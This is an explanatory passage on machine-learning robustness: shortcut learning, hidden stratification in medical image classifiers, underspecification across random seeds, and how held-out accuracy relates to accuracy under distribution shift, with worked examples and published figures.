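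If the two cues err independently, a classifier minimises its average logarithmic loss by multiplying their odds, 19 to 1 for the background and 4 to 1 for shape. For a cow on sand with a correctly measured shape, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of "camel", a confidence of 83%. If the shape measurement is also wrong, the odds rise to 76 to 1. This classifier therefore gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, and everything else right.

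Training has worked as designed, because no other way of using these two cues gives a lower average loss. The classifier scores 95% on the held-out test, which does not expose the problem because the test photographs have the same mix of backgrounds as the training photographs. A classifier that ignored the background would score 80%, so a team comparing the two would discard it, even though it would recognise 80% of cows on sand and the one they kept recognises none. Testing on more photographs from the same source would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

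A model does not always follow a shortcut. If shape were right 97% of the time, its odds of 32 to 1 would outweigh the background. But if *every* training cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, nothing in the data would show that the background is irrelevant.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many failures that look unrelated arise because models learn shortcuts. The paper groups the rules a classifier could learn by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended rule still works.

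In the training pictures of their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two perfectly: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). A held-out test cannot distinguish between these rules. The random starting weights can influence which one a network learns. A simple three-layer network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way. The design of a network therefore affects which shortcuts it can learn.

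Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on what the network was meant to learn as well as what it learned. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer. For most real tasks nobody can write that rule down, which is why people use machine learning. In practice, researchers identify a shortcut by choosing a change that should not affect the answer, such as moving a cow to a beach, and checking whether it does.

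A network learns a shortcut when the data offers one, as when cows mostly stand on grass, and the training lets the network rely on it without combining it with other evidence. The usual loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets do not remove opportunities for shortcuts, because the biases are systematic and grow with the data. In one of their language examples, BERT, a widely used language model of the time, picked the correct line of an argument more often than chance by detecting words such as "not".

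Animals also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have at best crude colour vision. Psychologists have a rule against crediting an animal with a higher ability when a simpler one explains its behaviour, and Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machine learning. The rule is a sensible default, but establishing that a given network uses a shortcut takes an experiment.

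#### Texture against shape

Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common assumption that convolutional networks recognise objects by their shapes. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface texture of another, to make images whose shape and texture suggest different objects. The best-known image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, gave "Indian elephant" a score of 63.9%, and its next two choices were a lemur and a black swan. Across the full set of these images, networks tended to classify by texture, whereas people tended to classify by shape.

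When the researchers then trained the same network design on a restyled version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer reliably indicated the category, it learned to use shape. The design had therefore been capable of using shape, but texture was enough to classify the ordinary photographs. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on fragile patterns, in which changing only the data also changed what a network relied on. The result concerns convolutional networks from 2018, and texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than grass, since an elephant's skin is part of the elephant.

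### Shortcuts in medical images

The medical studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

#### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after applying ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

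| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged as melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Because each mole was compared with itself, the ink is the only plausible reason for the 41 extra false alarms. The AUC fell only a little because the ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, leaving much of their order intact. A team that looked only at the AUC could have missed the problem. The classifier did even better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, which suggests that other things around the mole also misled it, although cropping changes the framing too. The researchers think marked melanomas were probably common in the training images, but they did not test this.

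#### Recognising the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A classifier trained on combined Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

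Much of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital, because the data pooled two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. About 91% of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays were from the NIH. Given one random X-ray with pneumonia and one without, a program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would order the pair correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73. Ties count half and add about 0.13, which brings its AUC to about 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured. When they scored their classifier within each hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The classifier therefore did no worse in Indiana than at either of those hospitals.

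A second network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network did not need them to identify the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression could all help reveal the source.

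To test whether the classifier used the hospital as a cue, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on internal data and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The internal rise is clear evidence that the classifier used the hospital as a cue. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

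#### COVID-19 and the source of the data

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data often had positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH and 408 positive ones taken largely from figures in scientific papers. They built a second dataset entirely from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

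Classifiers trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. Their margin over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, fell by roughly half, though the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, described this as accuracy falling by half. Simpler networks showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which counts against the explanation that the two datasets defined COVID-19 differently.

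DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. With the new marker, the classifier's odds against COVID-19 in the negative image fell from about a million to one to roughly even. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the classifier's COVID-19 score far more than random patches did. Real signs of disease were available to the classifier as well. An image generator that the team trained to make negative X-rays look positive altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

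Testing at another hospital exposed these shortcuts but would not expose every shortcut. The team found that networks can detect a patient's sex from an X-ray almost as well in outside data as in their own. If men made up more of the positive cases in both places, a classifier could rely on sex and still do well in the outside test.

### Hidden stratification

A classifier that relies on a shortcut does badly on the subgroup of cases where the cue is missing or misleading. It can also do badly on subgroups for other reasons. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) calls the general problem hidden stratification: the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains, how it performs and what happens to patients. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly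 solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. Both the classifier and the person who computes its score receive only that one label. Since serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, the overlooked subset may well be the dangerous one.

#### The collapsed-lung classifier

Doctors treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. A shorter version of the study, by Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), gives the figures for a classifier trained on the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

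The classifier had an AUC of 0.87 on pneumothorax overall, close to the published result for that design. Its AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. Its positive answers were correct 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% of the time for those without. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The patients for whom a warning would be useful are those who haven't been treated, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

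Testing at another hospital might not reveal this, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. Zech and colleagues had raised the same worry about drains in 2018, warning that a model using a cue from common medical practice could generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

#### Three ways to look for subgroups

The researchers use the term "error auditing" for reviewing a model's mistakes by eye, as Oakden-Rayner did with the drains. It can reveal subgroups that nobody thought of in advance, but the reviewer has to notice a pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to appear.

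In "schema completion", an expert lists the subgroups beforehand and labels the test data accordingly. Researchers did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. The 90.0% figure is rough because there were only 38 subtle fractures. The method misses any subgroup the expert leaves off the list, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

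The same method showed that a weak subgroup need not be rare. In a public set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, yet the classifier's AUC for it was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. Metal implants made up only 11% and had an AUC of 0.98. Joint disease is subtle, whereas implants are easy to see. The original labels had also marked only 60% of joint disease cases as abnormal, probably because radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. The researchers consider this gap unlikely to harm patients, since joint disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

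The third approach uses a standard clustering algorithm to group the test images in each category by the network's internal responses. The researchers then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. In the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, against 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the groups could have spotted the difference. In the limb X-rays, the two groups had nearly the same rates of joint disease and implants. Researchers have since developed more elaborate automatic methods.

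To test the causes directly, the researchers used CIFAR-100, which groups 100 kinds of object into 20 broad categories of five. They trained a network on the broad labels alone. In some categories, accuracy on the worst kind was over 30 percentage points below the category's average. When they assigned images to the five kinds at random, the variation between kinds shrank by 66% on average, so most of it was not due to chance. After they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole and from 78% to 64% on dolphins.

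### Remedies and what they require

#### Giving small groups more weight

If minimising the average error causes the problem, one remedy is to minimise something else. Worst-group training, often called GroupDRO, solves

min over θ of max over g of E[ L(x, y; θ) | group g ],

where θ stands for the weights and g runs over a list of groups. In practice the program keeps raising the importance of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

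The cow and camel task has four groups, one for each combination of animal and background. If all four count equally, the background predicts the animal correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance. The best classifier then relies on shape and gets 80% right in every group. Accuracy on the ordinary held-out test drops from 95% to 80%, so a team that judges models by that test will conclude that the remedy made the model worse.

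Reweighting also needs examples of the rare combination. Among 10,000 training photographs, only 250 would show a cow on sand, and each would count 19 times as much as a photograph of a cow on grass. A large network can memorise 250 photographs without learning a general rule. If there were no such photographs, there would be nothing to reweight. Joseph Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, told the Allen School that the known techniques fail when the outcome and the data source match perfectly.

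Above all, somebody has to define the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images with incomplete records, notes that GroupDRO needs groups that are known or can be approximated well, and that clinically important failures don't always match the records developers have. Some newer methods need fewer group labels. JTT ("just train twice") trains a first model, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. DFR (deep feature reweighting) keeps most of a trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small set balanced across groups. Where disease labels are poor, some of the "errors" JTT emphasises will be correct answers to mislabelled images. JTT could therefore make a model worse on the limb X-rays, where 40% of the joint disease was labelled normal.

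Another option is to estimate the groups. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, proposed a method that infers subgroups from a network's internal responses and then trains to improve performance on the worst-performing one. It can only help with subgroups that those responses separate. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, such as slight differences in how a machine produced the image, even though that variation may still cause errors. In the older results, clustering separated the images with chest drains, which the classifier was evidently using, but a fault that blurs the disease without predicting the label may leave little trace for clustering to find.

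As of 2026, researchers still need to know what the groups are, at least in medical imaging. Giving one group extra weight can also harm another. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet demonstrated a technique that reliably improves performance on important subgroups without making it worse on others.

#### Balancing the data or removing the cue

Balancing a dataset works when the team knows which cue to balance. Zech and colleagues closed the gap between internal and outside scores by equalising the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. But they also found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a dataset balanced by hospital would still have contained this second cue. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers,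 and one stored its images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

Removing a cue from the image is simpler. Cropping out the ink reduced the melanoma classifier's false alarms from 58 to 3. Cropping out the hospital tokens would not have worked, because most other parts of the X-ray also identified the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

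Removing one cue can make another more influential. Suppose brightness also separates the cows from the camels, because deserts are sunnier, and is right 90% of the time. While the background is visible, its odds of 19 to 1 outweigh the 9 to 1 odds for brightness. If a developer cuts out every background and retrains the classifier, brightness becomes the strongest cue left, outweighing shape, which has odds of 4 to 1. The new classifier gets cows in bright sunlight wrong, and a test with cows on plain backgrounds in ordinary light would not show these errors.

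#### Collecting better data

DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the system will be used on. This removes the easiest shortcuts, but their own Spanish dataset shows that images from a single region can still contain many. They also recommend replacing the yes-or-no label with a measure of how much disease the X-ray shows, which ties the label more closely to the lungs.

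A model's scores can be unstable even when all the data come from one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 classifier trained on X-rays from 9,860 patients at one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out patients, far below the 0.99 that mixed sources can produce. On a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, it was 0.67. The second set extends eleven months further into the pandemic, so changes in the patients, their treatment or the equipment may explain part of the drop.

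## The 2020 underspecification study: equal test scores, different failures

A training program draws a neural network's starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples, and one number, the random seed, determines both. Training runs that differ only in their seed produce networks with different weights but usually almost identical held-out scores, so developers tend to treat the networks as interchangeable. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers mostly at Google, found that such networks can behave quite differently on inputs unlike the training data. They reported this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and the journal version appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2022.

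### Many models with one score

A pipeline is the whole procedure that developers follow to train and check a model. Let F be the set of models a pipeline could return, and let R(f) be the average error of a model f on the training distribution. The near-equally good models are

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε },

where R_min is the lowest error of any model in F and ε is a difference too small to matter. A held-out test can show that a model belongs to F*, but it gives no grounds for choosing between the members.

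A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models from F*. This is harmless if the models all behave the same way in use, but it matters when people need something the test does not measure, such as accuracy with a new type of camera, and only some of the models provide it. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Whether a model meets the unenforced requirements can then depend on the random seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

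Biased data causes a different kind of failure, one that every well-trained classifier shares, as in the cow and camel example. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a colour cue agreed with the label in 98% of the training examples but only 2% of the shifted test examples. A model trained in the ordinary way scored nearly 99% on the training data and 14% on the shifted test. A model that used only shape scored about 85% on both, which is too low on the training data for it to belong to F*.

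Retraining helps to tell the two problems apart. If a developer trains ten classifiers with different seeds and all ten fail on cows at the beach, the data or the network's design is probably responsible. If only four fail, the same pipeline can produce either result, depending on the seed. The developer can then in principle keep one of the other six without losing any held-out accuracy.

### An epidemic that early data cannot predict

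The simplest example in the study has only two unknown numbers. A standard epidemic model divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who are infectious and people who have recovered. If s is the share who can still catch it and i is the share who are infectious, then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D.

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could still catch the disease, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. The term βsi gives new infections and i/D gives recoveries.

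At the start almost nobody has had the disease, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate that difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day, and β = 0.7 with D = 2 gives the same rate, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 a day. In both cases infections double about every three and a half days.

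The two epidemics later separate. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R₀, where R₀ = βD is the number of people each case infects at the start. The share of the population infectious at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R₀ | Share infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.5% |

A program that fits the model to early case counts still returns only one pair of numbers and one forecast. D'Amour and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and is also used to train neural networks, and found that the forecast depended on the starting values. A few more weeks of data may not be enough to show which pair is right. Once 5% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate is 18.5% a day for one pair and 16.5% for the other, a difference that patchy reporting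 could easily hide. Outside information is more useful, because if doctors measure how long patients stay infectious and find that D is 10, then β must be 0.3.

### Random features and genetic risk scores

The study next examines random-feature models, which can have as many weights as a neural network but are simple enough for exact mathematical analysis. Such a model passes its input through a large layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. Two models with separately drawn random layers have almost the same error on ordinary test data. But the researchers could construct a shift in the inputs that greatly raised one model's error and raised the other's far less.

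A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose models A and B use the same helpful signal, but each also responds to its own arbitrary direction in input space. If the training and test data barely vary along those two directions, the extra responses hardly affect either score. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A shift of length r along A's direction therefore moves A's output by r and B's by only about r/100. This is a worst case because the shift is designed around model A, and natural shifts may do much less harm.

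The genetic example uses real data. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so geneticists usually choose one variant from each cluster to represent the rest, and the choice is partly arbitrary. The researchers built 1,000 scores that differed only in these choices, using data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database.

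The 1,000 scores performed about equally well on other British participants. Their performance varied more on non-British participants, and a score's rank in the British group was a poor guide to its rank in the non-British group. One likely reason is that patterns of joint inheritance vary between populations, so a variant that represents its neighbours well in one group may represent them badly in another. The scores are simple weighted sums, so underspecification does not require a neural network.

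### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to check a required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

| Kind | What the tester does | Example from the study | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Scores the model separately on subgroups of the test data | Accuracy for each skin type | A record of each item's subgroup |
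| Shifted | Measures the average score on data from a different distribution | Eye images from a new type of camera | Correct answers for the new data |
| Contrastive | Changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes | Replacing "man" with "woman" in a sentence | A change whose proper effect is known |

A stratified test would have revealed the collapsed-lung classifier's weakness on patients without chest drains. A shifted test can reveal a problem even if nobody knows which feature of the new data causes it. Contrastive tests can find faults that don't show up in average accuracy. If replacing a word turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. When the change shouldn't affect the answer, testers can also run contrastive tests without knowing the correct answers.

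Someone still has to decide what to test. Discover's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes the researchers as calling it "a major challenge" to design stress tests that suit an application and cover the ways it might fail.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

For the main image experiment, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. That spread is smaller than the sampling error of the 50,000-image test, about 0.19 points, so a developer would have had almost no reason to prefer one network over another.

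They then used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies common kinds of damage, such as pixelation, motion blur and changes in contrast or brightness, to the ImageNet test images. On strongly pixelated images, average accuracy was only about 20%, and the standard deviation across networks was roughly 2.4 points, about twenty times that on the undamaged images. Other kinds of damage produced smaller spreads. A network that did unusually well on one kind could do badly on another, so no single corruption test could identify the best network overall.

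More training data did not remove the variation. The researchers also tested a version of BiT ("Big Transfer"), a family of larger Google networks, that had first learned from 300 million images. They fine-tuned this network (trained it further on the task at hand) 30 times with different seeds. The 30 resulting models showed a similar pattern, even though they differed only in this last stage of training.

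They also tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, with varied angles and backgrounds. The networks' scores differed more than on ImageNet, but the standard deviation was still well under one percentage point.

All these networks are from 2020 or earlier, so their accuracies are outdated. The experimental design is still useful because any team can use it to measure how much of a model's behaviour depends on the random seed.

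### Medical images, language and hospital records

The first medical experiment used ten classifiers trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. They differed only in their seed, and all were trained on images from four types of camera. Their performance varied more on a fifth type than one would expect from the ordinary test. The researchers also compared the calibration of two of the ten and found it nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. In a clinic that used the fifth type, the same confidence score could therefore mean different things depending on which of the two classifiers produced it.

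A second set of ten classifiers identified skin conditions from photographs. Their overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied more. Laypeople with some training estimated the skin types from photographs, and D'Amour and Heller warn that some of these estimates may be wrong.

Both medical experiments are exploratory, since each involved only ten models, all from research pipelines rather than finished products. Small subgroups also make models look more different than they are. If the differences between two models arise independently from image to image, a subgroup a hundredth the size of the full test set will show ten times the spread by chance alone. A fair comparison therefore compares the subgroup with random subsets of the same size.

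For language, the researchers trained 100 models from five versions of BERT that had been pretrained with different seeds. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. The researchers paired a sentence about someone in a given occupation, such as a nurse, with the same sentence about a woman and then about a man. If the gap between the two scores follows the share of women in each occupation, the model is relying on an association between gender and work. The strength of this association varied with the seed, including the pretraining seed. Because most developers download a pretrained language model instead of training their own, one arbitrary seed can influence many products.

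In another experiment, models predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. These records reflect both the patient's condition and hospital routine, such as the hour when staff ordered a blood test. Models from the same pipeline differed in how heavily they relied on the routine. A model that relied on it heavily might do badly if the staff's schedule changed, even if the patients were no different.

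### What the press reported

Discover called underspecification a "previously unknown problem" and "an entirely new weakness". In the MIT Technology Review article *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed*, Heaven (2020) wrote that underspecification could be an even bigger problem than data shift, another name for distribution shift, and blamed underspecification for poor performance in every application the researchers had studied. A few months later, in an announcement of a talk by D'Amour with the same title, MIT Technology Review (2021) added that "there is no known cure".

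The paper calls underspecification "a key reason" for failures in use, and D'Amour and Heller list poor data and badly chosen prediction tasks as other causes that were already well known. The experiments also don't show that underspecification is a bigger problem than distribution shift. In most of them both contribute, because a shift in the inputs exposes differences between models that the ordinary test did not reveal.

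Underspecification explains why the models' performance varied, but not why their average performance fell. On strongly pixelated images, the 50 ResNet-50 networks lost on average more than 50 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary images. Every network suffered most of that loss, so an unlucky seed cannot explain it, since the seed raised or lowered the loss by only a few points.

D'Amour and Heller say the problem is hard to solve, but they recommend specific first steps, beginning with a written plan of stress tests for every pipeline meant for real use. Discover reported the stress tests and noted that the researchers aimed to detect underspecification, not to measure its full extent. The experiments probably underestimate it, because changing the seed explores only some of the models a pipeline could return.

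### How new and how large the problem is

Statisticians had long known that very different models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. D'Amour and colleagues mention later research on predictive multiplicity, which occurs when almost equally good models make conflicting predictions for the same person or input.

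Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two measures of how much near-equally good models disagree. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one of these models disagrees with the model in use. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single one disagrees with it. Both can exceed the models' error rates. Two classifiers that are each right 98.5% of the time disagree on 3% of inputs if they never err on the same input. With 50 such classifiers whose errors never overlap, at least one disagrees with the others on 75% of inputs. Real classifiers share many errors, so actual figures are usually much lower.

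Researchers who study multiplicity usually search for models that disagree. The 2020 study instead ran ordinary pipelines several times and found that they returned meaningfully different models, in fields from genetics to language. The underlying idea was old, so the study's contribution was its broad evidence that this happens in everyday practice.

Another objection is that some of the differences are small. The study divides each deviation by the standard deviation on the ordinary test, which makes the differences look large in its charts. For the ResNet-50 networks that unit is 0.11 points, so a network ten units below average is 1.1 points less accurate. A one-point difference hardly matters in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but in a screening programme for a million people it means 10,000 more wrong results. The differences on ObjectNet are too small to be a strong reason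 to choose one network over another, but those on pixelated images are large enough to affect the choice.

### Accuracy on the line

If held-out accuracy reliably predicted accuracy on shifted data, developers could simply choose the model with the best held-out score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that held-out accuracy is often a good predictor. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts the points fell close to a straight line.

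The line is clearest when each accuracy p is plotted as Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse normal function also used in the sphere bound and in randomised smoothing. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set that imitates the original (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | A new test set that imitates the original (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
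| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

To see why a line might appear, Miller and colleagues analysed an artificial task with two categories, each a round cloud of points in many dimensions. In the shifted data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor α, their spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

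Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

and the deviation from the line shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a held-out accuracy of 90% corresponds to 81.5% on shifted data, and 99% corresponds to 94.8%. The prediction fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the shift. The shift in the random-feature analysis was of just this kind, so the two mathematical results do not conflict.

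The experimental findings are also compatible. The line is fitted to models of very different quality, whereas the underspecification study compares models with the same held-out score. If shifted accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied collection of models, an R² of 0.99 still leaves a standard deviation of about 1 point around the line. An R² of 0.94, the figure for brightness changes on CIFAR-10, leaves about 2.4 points. (These deviations are approximate because the published fits use the converted scale.) Held-out accuracy can therefore separate good models from poor ones and still be little help in choosing among the best.

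For some shifts, there is no clear linear relation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Classifiers with a held-out accuracy of 95% scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new samples. The range stayed wide after the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images narrowed the range considerably but did not eliminate it.

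Simple noise can also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across the image in the same way as the photographs. Their artificial task predicts this difference, which suggests that the structure of a shift matters as well as its size.

Later researchers found cases in which better held-out accuracy goes with worse accuracy elsewhere. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes natural, correctly labelled images on which many standard models lose about 20% accuracy as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The researchers selected the images to have this effect, so the result shows that such images exist, but not how often a system would meet them. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports similar reversals in earlier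 publications, including on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a task with well-known shortcuts in its training data. The researchers who published those three results also studied question answering under milder shifts, and found that the two accuracies rose together.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one set of conditions that produces a reversal. In its first experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted the label in the training data, and some training labels were wrong. The reversal appeared in networks trained until they fitted even the wrong labels. It disappeared when the researchers corrected the labels or stopped training early. Noisy labels and misleading cues are both common in practice, and a developer whose data has both should not count on held-out accuracy to rank models for use elsewhere.

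### What ensembles and added requirements can fix

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging them, which reduces the influence of any one seed. If ten models vary independently, averaging them reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √10, or about three. An input on which ten models with nearly equal test scores give different answers is also a good candidate for human review.

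Averaging does not supply missing information. In the epidemic example, the average of the two peaks is about 17% of the population, which matches neither forecast, so a planner would do better to see both. An ensemble also keeps any fault that its members share. The 50 ResNet-50 networks all did badly on strongly pixelated images, so combining them could not restore most of the lost accuracy. If every member relies on the background to recognise cows, they will all misidentify a cow on a beach, and so will the ensemble.

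Adding a requirement addresses underspecification more directly. The simplest way is to train many models, run a stress test on each and keep the best. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of 50 networks would typically score about 5 points above the average on pixelated images, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Part of that lead may be luck, so the developer should test the chosen network again on new images. It may also be mediocre on blurred images, so each further requirement needs its own test. Each retraining can produce a different member of F*, so a stress test passed by the old model is only weak evidence about its replacement.

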